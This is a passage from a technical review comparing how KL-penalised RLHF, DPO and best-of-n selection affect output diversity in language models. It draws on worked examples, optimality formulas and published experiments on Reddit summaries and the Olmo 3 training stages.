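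Best-of-n can also multiply an output's probability by at most $n$, because $F$ never exceeds 1, while the tilted distribution has no such limit. If the reference model produces a particular story once in a million tries, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million, but the tilted distribution can make it nearly certain if $\beta$ is small enough. Best-of-16 therefore cannot collapse onto one exact text when every text is rare, though it can still collapse onto one kind of text, because a kind that makes up 10% of the reference model's outputs has an 81% chance of appearing at least once among 16 samples.

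### Win rate and expected reward

Gui and colleagues asked which distribution wins most often against the reference model at a given KL divergence. A win depends only on which output has the higher reward, so they replaced the reward with its rank $F$. The optimal distribution is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{cF(r(y))}$, where $c$ sets the strength. The best-of-n weight $F^{n-1}$ equals $e^{(n-1)\log F}$. Near the top of the ranking, $\log F$ is close to $F - 1$, so the two weightings nearly agree on the outputs that receive most of the probability.

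For continuous rewards, best-of-n beats a single sample from the reference model with probability $n/(n+1)$, or 94% at $n = 16$. It falls furthest short of the optimum at $n = 2$, where it wins 66.7% of comparisons and the highest win rate possible at the same divergence from the reference model is 67.6%. Beirami and colleagues found that $n/(n+1)$ is an upper bound on the win rate for discrete outputs.

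Win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning output is. The tilted distribution maximizes expected reward for a given divergence, and best-of-n can fall well short of it. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs that have reference probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. In this example, best-of-n has a noticeably lower expected reward than a tilted distribution at the same divergence until $n$ reaches about 50.

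The same paper proposes a softer form of selection, which draws $n$ candidates and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. As $n$ grows, its output distribution approaches the tilted distribution with $\beta = \lambda$, and the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most $\sinh^2(1/(2\lambda))/n$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and 16 samples, this bound is under 0.09 nats. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the bound falls below 1 nat only with more than 5,500 samples.

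Selection can therefore approximate the target distribution of penalised training. Training can also imitate selection. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the best and worst of $n$ samples so that a single draw would resemble a best-of-$n$ output. If a trained model and a selection method differ in variety, the cause may be their target distributions or how closely each approximates its target.

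### Variety at the same divergence

These optimality results concern reward and win rate, and imply little about variety. To see what can happen to variety, suppose a model answers a story prompt with a comedy 60% of the time, a tragedy 30% of the time and a ghost story 10% of the time. Every comedy receives a reward of 1.0, every tragedy 1.1 and every ghost story 1.2.

Best-of-16 returns a comedy only when all sixteen draws are comedies, which has probability $0.6^{16}$, or about 0.0003. It returns a tragedy when the draws include at least one tragedy and no ghost story, which has probability $0.9^{16} - 0.6^{16}$, or 0.185. It returns a ghost story with the remaining probability, 0.815. The table compares best-of-n with tilted distributions that have the same KL divergence. The effective number of kinds equals the Vendi score for a large sample if stories of different kinds have nothing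 in common and stories of the same kind count as identical.

| Distribution | Comedy | Tragedy | Ghost story | KL (nats) | Mean reward | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 | 1.050 | 2.45 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.130 | 0.526 | 0.344 | 0.52 | 1.121 | 2.64 |
| Tilted, $\beta = 0.0755$ | 0.191 | 0.359 | 0.450 | 0.52 | 1.126 | 2.84 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.000 | 0.185 | 0.815 | 1.62 | 1.181 | 1.62 |
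| Tilted, $\beta = 0.035$ | 0.017 | 0.145 | 0.839 | 1.62 | 1.182 | 1.64 |

Selection has no advantage in variety here. At a divergence of 1.62 nats the two methods are almost identical, and at 0.52 nats the tilted distribution is more varied. If best-of-n preserves more variety than training in practice, it must do so for another reason, perhaps because its divergence is smaller or because training misses its optimum.

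The example also shows that fitting a generator to preferences can increase variety. Best-of-4 raises the effective number of kinds from 2.45 to 2.64, because rarer kinds score higher and mild selection evens out the proportions. If the rewards are reversed so that comedies score highest, best-of-4 returns a comedy 97% of the time and the effective number drops to 1.13. The KL divergence is 0.41 nats in that case, compared with 0.52 nats when variety rose. Matching two methods on KL divergence therefore does not match them on variety, since it doesn't determine even whether variety rises or falls.

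### What happens to minority preferences

People who compare outputs often disagree. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculated what penalised training does with such disagreement. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is $\log(p/(1-p))$, and the ratio formula becomes

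$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference model is indifferent between the answers and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives each answer as often as raters prefer it. Smaller values of $\beta$ raise the raters' odds to the power $1/\beta$. Slocum and colleagues report that $\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. At $\beta = 0.1$, a 60% majority has odds of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the optimal policy gives the majority answer 98% of the time. With an 80% majority, it gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

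Best-of-4 returns the majority answer whenever it appears at least once in four draws. With equal reference probabilities and a noiseless reward, this happens with probability $1 - 0.5^4$, or 94%. The size of the majority makes no difference, because best-of-4 uses only the ranking of the answers by reward. With a majority of 51%, best-of-4 still returns the majority answer 94% of the time, but the tilted distribution at $\beta = 0.1$ returns it only 60% of the time. Best-of-n can therefore remove more variety than training when raters only slightly prefer one answer.

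The 94% figure is an extreme case because real reward scores also vary with length, accuracy and many other features of a text. If those features affect the score much more than the choice between the two answers does, the highest-scoring of four texts will contain the majority answer only slightly more often than a randomly chosen text.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that penalised training would make a model choose one of two synonyms nearly every time even when raters have no strong preference, but this depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$ a 51% majority becomes 98%, whereas at $\beta = 0.1$ both words remain common.

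They blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety. However, one can split the penalty into two parts:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)].$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the model's entropy, so the penalty includes a bonus for variety, and removing the penalty would make the collapse complete. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the reward term and treats the penalty as counteracting it, which describes the formula better. But a single coefficient, $\beta$, controls both the entropy bonus and the pull towards the reference model, so a developer who raises it to gain variety also gives up some of the reward.

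Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the entropy bonus its own coefficient, $\alpha$. With two possible answers, the optimal probability of each is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$ gives ordinary RLHF or DPO, and setting $\alpha$ to 1 restores the raters' proportions, apart from the influence of the reference model. Raising $\alpha$ acts like raising the temperature over whole texts, so their order from most to least likely stays the same. Ordinary temperature acts on each token separately, so at high settings one badly chosen token can spoil the rest of the text.

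In their chat experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and with SPL at several values of $\alpha$, keeping $\beta$ at 0.1. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and plotted three diversity metrics against three quality metrics. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO sampled at higher token temperatures for all nine pairs of metrics. When they also sampled from DPO with top-k, nucleus and a third kind of truncated sampling, SPL gave a better trade-off for six of the nine.

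They also tested whether variety helps with mathematics, sampling 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from two datasets. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where repeating the most promising approach makes sense. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school questions, SPL beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO with a higher temperature by 4% when each model had 128 attempts. In a third experiment, they examined the probabilities that models assign to multiple-choice answers. DPO made the model more overconfident than it had been after supervised fine-tuning, and SPL with a higher $\alpha$ corrected this at similar accuracy.

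These experiments support the claim that a larger entropy bonus increases variety with less loss of quality than a higher token temperature does. They don't test whether the DPO models had reached the extreme probabilities in the formula. Proportional representation also isn't always desirable. Raters of the chat data disagreed in 37% of cases, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this disagreement is probably random error. Amplifying the majority somewhat would then filter out some mistakes, as a vote does.

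### Why a trained model may miss the optimum

Methods such as PPO learn from outputs that the current model produces, so an output that the model stops producing also stops affecting the training. For a model with a separate adjustable score $\theta_y$ for every output, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_y} = \pi(y)\left[a(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[a]\right],\qquad a(y) = r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

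As $\pi(y)$ falls towards 0, the logarithm makes $a(y)$ larger, but $\pi(y)$ shrinks faster, so the gradient vanishes. Rare outputs are also seldom sampled. If tragedies fall to one story in 100,000 and each update uses 1,000 stories, only about one update in a hundred will contain a tragedy. A kind of story that almost disappears by chance early in training may therefore stay rare, even if the optimum would give it a substantial share.

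The objective also gives little reward for recovering lost kinds of output. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, usually called the reverse KL, is an average over the model's own outputs, so kinds missing from the model contribute nothing to it. Dropping them still carries some penalty, because their probability moves to the remaining kinds, which then exceed their target shares. *TMPO* (2026), a method for fine-tuning diffusion models, therefore goes slightly too far in concluding from the missing contribution that collapse carries no penalty. *CoDMD* (2026), which concerns fast video generation, gives the exact penalty when the kinds don't overlap. A model that reproduces one kind perfectly and drops the others has a divergence of minus the logarithm of that kind's target share.

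In the story example with $\beta = 0.035$, a model that writes only ghost stories has a divergence of $-\log 0.839$, or 0.176 nats, from the optimum. Multiplying this by $\beta$ gives the resulting reduction in the objective, about 0.006 units of reward. Dropping only the comedies lowers the objective by 0.0006. The objective penalises both, but ordinary noise in a training run could easily hide differences this small.

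A model may also be unable to represent the tilted distribution, as Korbak and colleagues note. *CoDMD* works out the extreme case of a model that can represent only one kind at a time, where minimising the reverse KL selects the kind with the largest target share. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, illustrate the same problem by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL, which averages over the target's outputs instead, spreads it over both. When they replaced the bell curve with a flexible table of probabilities, minimising either KL recovered both peaks. They count large generative models as flexible. If they are right, limited capacity is a less likely cause of diversity loss than lost samples.

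If training stops early, the model may instead keep more variety than it would have at the optimum.

### Does the KL penalty protect variety?

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted distribution as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. They argue that this explains why training with a KL penalty preserves the fluency and diversity of the original model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes a formal version of this claim. It states that every output the reference model can produce keeps a non-zero probability at the optimum, and concludes that the model cannot collapse.

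GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula but reach the opposite conclusion, because a non-zero probability can still be negligible. They describe $\beta = 0.001$ as a common value. At that setting, if two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimum makes the better one more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. In the Bayesian reading, this $\beta$ is equivalent to applying the evidence $e^{r(y)}$ a thousand times, so even a varied prior can easily lead to a narrow posterior. Korbak and colleagues are right that the penalty prevents the total collapse of unpenalised training, but how much variety survives depends on $\beta$ and on the gaps between rewards.

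The ratio formula also gives the value of $\beta$ at which two outputs become equally likely: their reward difference divided by the difference in their log reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with one common answer worth 0.75 and a rarer one worth 1.0. The formula predicted that the optimum would switch from favouring the common answer to favouring the rare one at $\beta = 0.132$, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10. In the story example, weakening the penalty first increases variety and then eliminates it. The three crossing points are at 0.144, 0.112 and 0.091. At $\beta = 0.1$, the shares are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, and the effective number of kinds is 2.98 out of 3.

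GX-Chen and colleagues also consider correct answers with equal rewards. At the optimum, these answers have the same relative probabilities as under the reference model for any $\beta$, so a correct answer that was rare stays rare compared with the others. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they define a diverse optimum as one in which every high-reward output has a high probability. But the optimum keeps all of the reference model's variety among these correct answers.

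Their experiment with equal rewards produced a stronger effect. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for each. Across several values of $\beta$ and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the original proportions, so it cannot explain the runs that settled on 2. Those runs point to the vanishing gradient for unsampled outputs, or to some other feature of the training process.

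Some researchers hope to preserve variety by changing the divergence used in the penalty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that work on automatically checked rewards has concentrated on the reverse KL and neglected the alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues derived the optimum for a forward KL penalty, which is $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the three kinds of story at $\beta = 0.035$, this gives shares of about 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, or 1.91 effective kinds compared with 1.64 for the reverse KL. The comparison is rough because the same $\beta$ does not mean the same strength under both penalties, but it shows that the forward penalty doesn't guarantee an even spread.

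Their own remedy changes the rewards. For each output above a quality threshold, it replaces the reward with

$$r(z) + \beta\left[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right],$$

where $z$ is a good output that the reference model produces often. Rare good outputs receive a bonus just large enough to make all good outputs equally probable at the optimum. In the task with two numbers, many runs with this change produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

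The effects were smaller on creative writing. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat prompts with a reward model. Two ordinary reinforcement-learning methods lowered embedding-based diversity from 0.220 to about 0.193. The average number of functionally distinct answers fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other, well within the margin of error. The modified reward gave 4.14 distinct answers with a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one, but did not restore the embedding-based diversity. None of these models came close to giving a single answer, so the ordinary methods lost far less variety on this task than the low-$\beta$ optimum would imply.

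## Experiments that compare RLHF with best-of-n in language models

In theory, best-of-n has no built-in advantage in variety over penalised training at the same KL divergence. But a real training run may move much further from the reference model than selection does, or miss its optimum, so the two have to be compared by experiment. Kirk and colleagues did this in 2023 and presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2024. Their models are old and small by current standards, but the researchers applied RLHF and best-of-n to the same starting model with the same reward model.

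### Summaries of Reddit posts

The main task was to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Kirk and colleagues produced the SFT model by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model, on about 120,000 posts with summaries written by people. They trained the reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summary pairs. For RLHF they used PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05, and for selection they used best-of-16 on the SFT model's summaries. To save computation, they trained only the last fifth of each model's layers.

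They judged quality by asking GPT-4 whether it preferred a model's summary to a reference summary. Best-of-16 won most often, followed by RLHF and then SFT. The order was the same for news articles, which the models had not seen in fine-tuning. On this task, then, any variety that best-of-16 kept did not come at the expense of quality. (RLHF did beat best-of-16 on a second task, instruction following.)

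Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each post, and among these, RLHF's were much less varied than SFT's on EAD and embedding distance. Across the 500 test posts, RLHF's summaries were also less varied on both measures, but the difference was much smaller. NLI scores did not differ meaningfully in either case. The LLaMA scores are presented in charts without exact values, but the axes of one chart give a rough idea of the size of the differences. The EAD axis runs from about 0.4 to 0.8 for summaries of the same post, and only from about 0.85 to 0.87 across posts.

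Best-of-16 outputs for different posts were at least as varied as those from supervised fine-tuning, measured by expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams and embedding distance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone cannot explain why RLHF made outputs for different posts less varied.

### Exact scores from a second family of models

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with five OPT models of 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters and published the scores. Best-of-n chose from 64 samples instead of 16. The scores for the largest model are averages over three ways of splitting the data: by post length, sentiment and subreddit.

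| OPT 6.7B | SFT | RLHF | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, same post | 0.79 | 0.07 | not reported |
| Embedding distance, same post | 0.45 | 0.06 | not reported |
| NLI, same post | 0.06 | −1.54 | not reported |
| EAD, across posts | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Embedding distance, across posts | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| NLI, across posts | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Sixteen identical summaries would have an EAD of about 1/16, or 0.06. The RLHF model's score of 0.07 is barely above that, so it must have written almost the same summary every time for a given post, which is mode collapse for a single prompt. Across posts, however, its summaries were as varied as the SFT model's, because each post had its own summary. The smallest OPT model lost variety across posts as well, with an EAD of 0.69 after RLHF compared with 0.86 after SFT and 0.85 for best-of-64.

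Best-of-n does less well in the OPT scores than in the LLaMA charts. At every model size, best-of-64 scored below SFT on diversity across posts, by 0.01 on EAD and by 0.01 to 0.03 on embedding distance. In the largest model it also scored slightly below RLHF. These figures don't show best-of-n matching SFT, although Kirk and colleagues say that the LLaMA trends hold for OPT. Choosing from 64 samples is stronger selection than choosing from 16, and this may explain the difference. The gaps are too small for either result to be strong evidence about best-of-n.

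### The missing measurement

Kirk and colleagues left best-of-n out of both the chart and the table that report per-prompt diversity, meaning diversity among summaries of the same post. An appendix plot of diversity against win rate lists best-of-n in its legend, but the text and tables give no per-prompt score for it. The study therefore does not establish that best-of-n preserves per-prompt diversity.

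Best-of-n's diversity across prompts does not show how much its outputs vary for a single prompt. After RLHF, the largest OPT model's summaries of different posts were as diverse as the SFT model's, but it produced nearly the same summary each time it was given the same post. Best-of-n could behave similarly if the reward model always favoured one way of summarising a given post.

The number of samples required may be one reason for the omission. Sixteen independent best-of-16 summaries of one post require 256 samples, so 500 posts require 128,000, compared with 8,000 for an SFT or RLHF model. Metrics that average over pairs can be estimated with fewer. One can draw 32 summaries of a post, split them at random into two groups of 16 and measure the distance between the two winners. The winners are independent best-of-16 outputs, so averaging this distance over 500 posts gives an unbiased estimate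 from 16,000 samples. EAD and the Vendi score depend on the whole set of outputs and would still need all 256 samples per post.

After RLHF, the largest OPT model came close to repeating a single summary word for word. Best-of-16 would not do this if every exact summary is rare under the SFT model, but it could still return sixteen paraphrases of the same summary.

Sampling temperature complicates even the across-prompt comparison, because Kirk and colleagues do not say which setting they used for best-of-16 in the diversity chart. They describe their diversity measurements as using a temperature of 1, but their main experiments used 0.7 for best-of-16 because it gave better summaries than 1. If the chart also used 0.7, best-of-16 matched SFT despite a setting that normally reduces variety. If it used 1, the diversity score comes from a version of best-of-16 that wrote worse summaries than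 the one in the main quality comparison.

### Where the expected effect did not appear

Kirk and colleagues also ran initial diversity tests on the AlpacaFarm models, which follow general instructions, and found no meaningful differences. They suggest that the metrics suit short outputs better than long ones, and that RLHF models' tendency to give longer answers may have distorted the scores. The SFT model's outputs may also have been less varied to begin with, because it was trained on another model's answers. Their evidence that RLHF reduces variety therefore comes entirely from summarisation, where they say variety matters less than it does for a chatbot.

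They also tried to recover variety by strengthening the KL penalty, training LLaMA models with coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Stronger penalties made summaries of the same post less varied and generally worse. The drop in variety is surprising because, with a large enough coefficient, the optimum of the penalised objective is close to the reference model, so its variety should be close to that of SFT.

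This result is hard to explain if the trained models were near their optimum. Kirk and colleagues offer no explanation, and one sweep on one task is not enough to tell whether the problem lies with PPO in general or with these particular runs. Still, a developer cannot assume that a higher coefficient will preserve variety, even though the formula for the optimum suggests it will.

### How far each method moves from the reference model

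Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared how well reinforcement learning and best-of-n improve true quality when the reward model is imperfect, testing both at many optimisation strengths. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy and tracked the gold score. Their main reinforcement-learning runs used PPO without a KL penalty.

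Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, they found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d),$$

where the constants are fitted separately for each method (and $\beta$ here is not the coefficient of the KL penalty). Both curves rise and then fall, because strong optimisation eventually exploits the proxy's errors.

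Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the gold score, and the score also began to decline at a far higher divergence. Best-of-n always samples from the initial model, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$ and was still about 10 nats at $n = 60{,}000$. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

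Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how strongly different methods have optimised a model. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without changing the score. A small but well-targeted change can also greatly alter the model's behaviour while adding little divergence.

For example, suppose that every answer contains ten places where the reference model chooses between two synonyms with equal probability, and that the choices are independent and don't affect the reward. If training happens to make the model always choose the same synonym in each place, the KL divergence rises by $10\log 2$, or 6.9 nats, which is more than best-of-1,000 can produce. The reward and the variety of ideas stay the same, but the wording becomes more uniform. Best-of-n would not change these probabilities, because it reweights outputs only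 by their reward.

Such side effects could make training lose more variety than selection at a similar reward, even though the two methods have similar optimal distributions. Gao and colleagues measured reward, not diversity, so their results do not show that this happens. Kirk and colleagues' experiment is at least consistent with a large gap in divergence. The axis on their chart of KL divergence during PPO training extends to 15, while the divergence of best-of-16 cannot exceed 1.84 nats.

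The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that best-of-n can be compared with PPO in some contexts because one can measure the KL divergence of best-of-n from any other model. This measurement is valid, but two methods with the same divergence from a model may have lost different kinds and amounts of variety. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies found best-of-n competitive with or better than RLHF in the reward achieved at a given divergence. That is a reason to prefer best-of-n when staying close to the reference model matters, but it is not direct evidence about variety.

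Reward is a better basis for comparison than KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the scores early on and a higher peak gold score. A fair test of diversity would therefore compare RLHF and best-of-n at similar quality and report their KL divergences separately.

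Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so in effect it worked like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Several groups have trained models to produce answers like those of best-of-n in a single draw, which avoids drawing $n$ samples for every answer. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) lists four such methods, including the one by Gui and colleagues. These methods could also help show why training and selection might differ in variety. If a model trained towards the best-of-n distribution turned out less varied than best-of-n itself, the cause would be the training, since the target is the same.

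Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, train the model to minimise its reverse KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution, a method they call vBoN. They also derive a simpler objective that is a lower bound on the original:

$$L(\pi) = (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log F(r(y))\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $F(r(y))$ is again the rank of the output's reward, from 0 to 1. This is the ordinary penalised objective with a coefficient of 1 and with $(n-1)\log F$ as the reward. Its optimum is the best-of-n distribution when no two outputs have the same reward. *BOND* (2024), which describes another method of imitating best-of-n, draws the same connection with RLHF.

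Before training, Amini and colleagues estimate $F$ by scoring a few hundred samples from the reference model. They found no detectable difference between estimates from 250 samples and from 600. $n$ is then a setting in the objective, so raising it requires no extra samples.

Their first experiment trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews. They compared vBoN with PPO, DPO and Gui and colleagues' method at many strengths. vBoN produced half of the models that achieved the best reward at each KL divergence, and half of the best models by win rate. Best-of-n itself did better than any of the trained models.

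The second experiment used the same kind of Reddit summaries as Kirk and colleagues, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and $n = 100$. A larger reward model, not used in training, scored the summaries. Best-of-n had the highest win rates and average rewards at all four sampling temperatures, from 0.25 to 1. vBoN clearly beat PPO at 0.25 and 0.5, and the two were about equal at 0.75 and 1. DPO and Gui and colleagues' method did well only at the two lower temperatures. At the higher ones, their average rewards fell close to or below that of the SFT model. For those two methods, a diversity score taken at temperature 1 would therefore be based on many poor summaries.

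Amini and colleagues mainly compare reward, win rate and KL divergence, so it remains unclear whether vBoN's outputs are as varied as those of best-of-n. They may be less varied, because minimizing the reverse KL divergence does little to restore kinds of output that a model has stopped producing.

One of their sample outputs also shows how an across-prompt measurement could miss a loss of variety in best-of-n. The post is by someone who worries that she and her boyfriend of three years have become boring. Of the four summaries, only the best-of-n one starts with the post's opening words. The evaluating reward model gives it 9.18, compared with 6.79 for vBoN, 4.59 for PPO and 3.08 for SFT. If the reward model regularly favoured copying the opening, repeated best-of-n summaries of this post would all start alike, while summaries of different posts would still differ. A single example cannot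 show that this happens often.

### Measurements since 2025

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured how much repeated best-of-n outputs for the same prompt vary. The closest is *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which uses best-of-2 to improve text that carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. It reports the number of different words divided by the total number of words across all answers in a set. For Llama 3.1 8B, best-of-2 selection raised this ratio from 0.1000 to 0.1034 with one watermark and from 0.1025 to 0.1056 with another.

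These figures agree with Kirk and colleagues' LLaMA result that mild selection does little harm to variety across prompts. But choosing between two samples is very weak selection, with a KL divergence of at most 0.19 nats. The ratio also rises when answers get shorter. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* argues that users experience variety across the whole set. That may be true for users who ask each question once, but not for those who ask for several versions of the same story.

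Other recent studies compare training methods. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a form of PPO that also rewards variety. On Reddit summaries, diversity was 16.7% higher than with ordinary RLHF for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and 6.2% higher for one with 7 billion. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) sampled 16 answers per question and found that RLHF reduced diversity in most settings. It also tested Soft Preference Learning, the method with a separate entropy bonus proposed by Slocum and colleagues. That method usually produced more varied answers than RLHF, but on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct its answers were the least varied of all the methods compared and lower in quality than the starting model's.

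The largest OPT model's near-total loss of diversity may not be typical of newer systems. Its per-prompt EAD on Reddit summaries fell from 0.79 to 0.07. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the same measure falls only from 0.90 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.84 in the finished instruction-following version of Olmo 3, an open language model.

Some researchers say best-of-n needs variety, since selection can only help if the candidates differ. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* that drawing candidates from varied prompts improves best-of-n results. Kirk and colleagues similarly suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be better for a model whose outputs will go through selection. With best-of-16, their largest OPT model after RLHF would produce sixteen nearly identical candidates.

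## Experiments that trace diversity through language-model training

Kirk and colleagues measured only the variety lost after supervised fine-tuning. To find out how much of the total loss preference fine-tuning causes, researchers need a copy of the model from after every training stage. Few developers publish these copies, but the makers of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, do. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses them to track variety from the pretrained base model to the finished versions.

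### Thirteen versions of one model

All 13 versions have 7 billion parameters and descend from the same base model. One line of training leads to Think, which writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through DPO on about 200,000 pairs, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Instruct, which answers directly, went through the same three stages on different data, some of it from several GPT models. Six more versions, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

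The researchers tested every version on 15 tasks, including summarising, coding, mathematics, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. They drew 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. They then removed Think's reasoning, so that only final answers were scored, and measured diversity with EAD, sentence-embedding distance, NLI and the Vendi score. The table shows how embedding distance changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks.

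| Line of training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

In Think, supervised fine-tuning accounts for the whole net loss, because the effects of DPO and reinforcement learning cancelled out. In Instruct, those two stages accounted for 28 of the 66 points lost. Kirk and colleagues used the kind of baseline that starts from the supervised model. By that measure, Instruct lost about 45% of its remaining variety in the later stages, while Think had no net loss. Preference fine-tuning can therefore look like a major cause of diversity loss or no cause, depending on the model and the baseline.

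The losses also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. When Instruct summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, diversity fell by 20 points in supervised fine-tuning and 53 in DPO. On stories, it fell by 49 points in supervised fine-tuning, 9 in DPO and 4 in reinforcement learning. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the losses were 65, 11 and 1 respectively. Supervised fine-tuning therefore caused most of the loss on tasks where users are likely to want variety, even in Instruct, the model that DPO affected more.

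Most of the loss was in meaning. Think's 16 stories for a prompt had an average embedding distance of 0.20, compared with 0.54 for the base model. Their wording was more varied, with an EAD of 0.80 compared with 0.23. The base model's low EAD may partly reflect repetition at a temperature of 0.6, since it rose to 0.36 at a temperature of 1. On Reddit summaries, Instruct's EAD was 0.69 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.68 at the end of training, while its NLI score fell from 0.90 to 0.84.

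RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety but also much of its unreliability. On GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics questions, the six RL-Zero versions answered between 50% and 61% correctly, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A language model judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred Think's and Instruct's 97% of the time. However, one coding version improved from under 2% to 67% on the programming test HumanEval without losing overall embedding distance, although its correct programs were somewhat more alike. For the most part, RL-Zero doesn't show that reinforcement learning can reach the quality of a finished model while keeping the base model's variety.

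### Data and method

Think and Instruct were trained with the same three methods but lost variety at different stages, which suggests that the training data matter. The researchers attribute Think's early loss to its two teachers, whose answers cover a narrow range. They recommend drawing supervised examples from more models.

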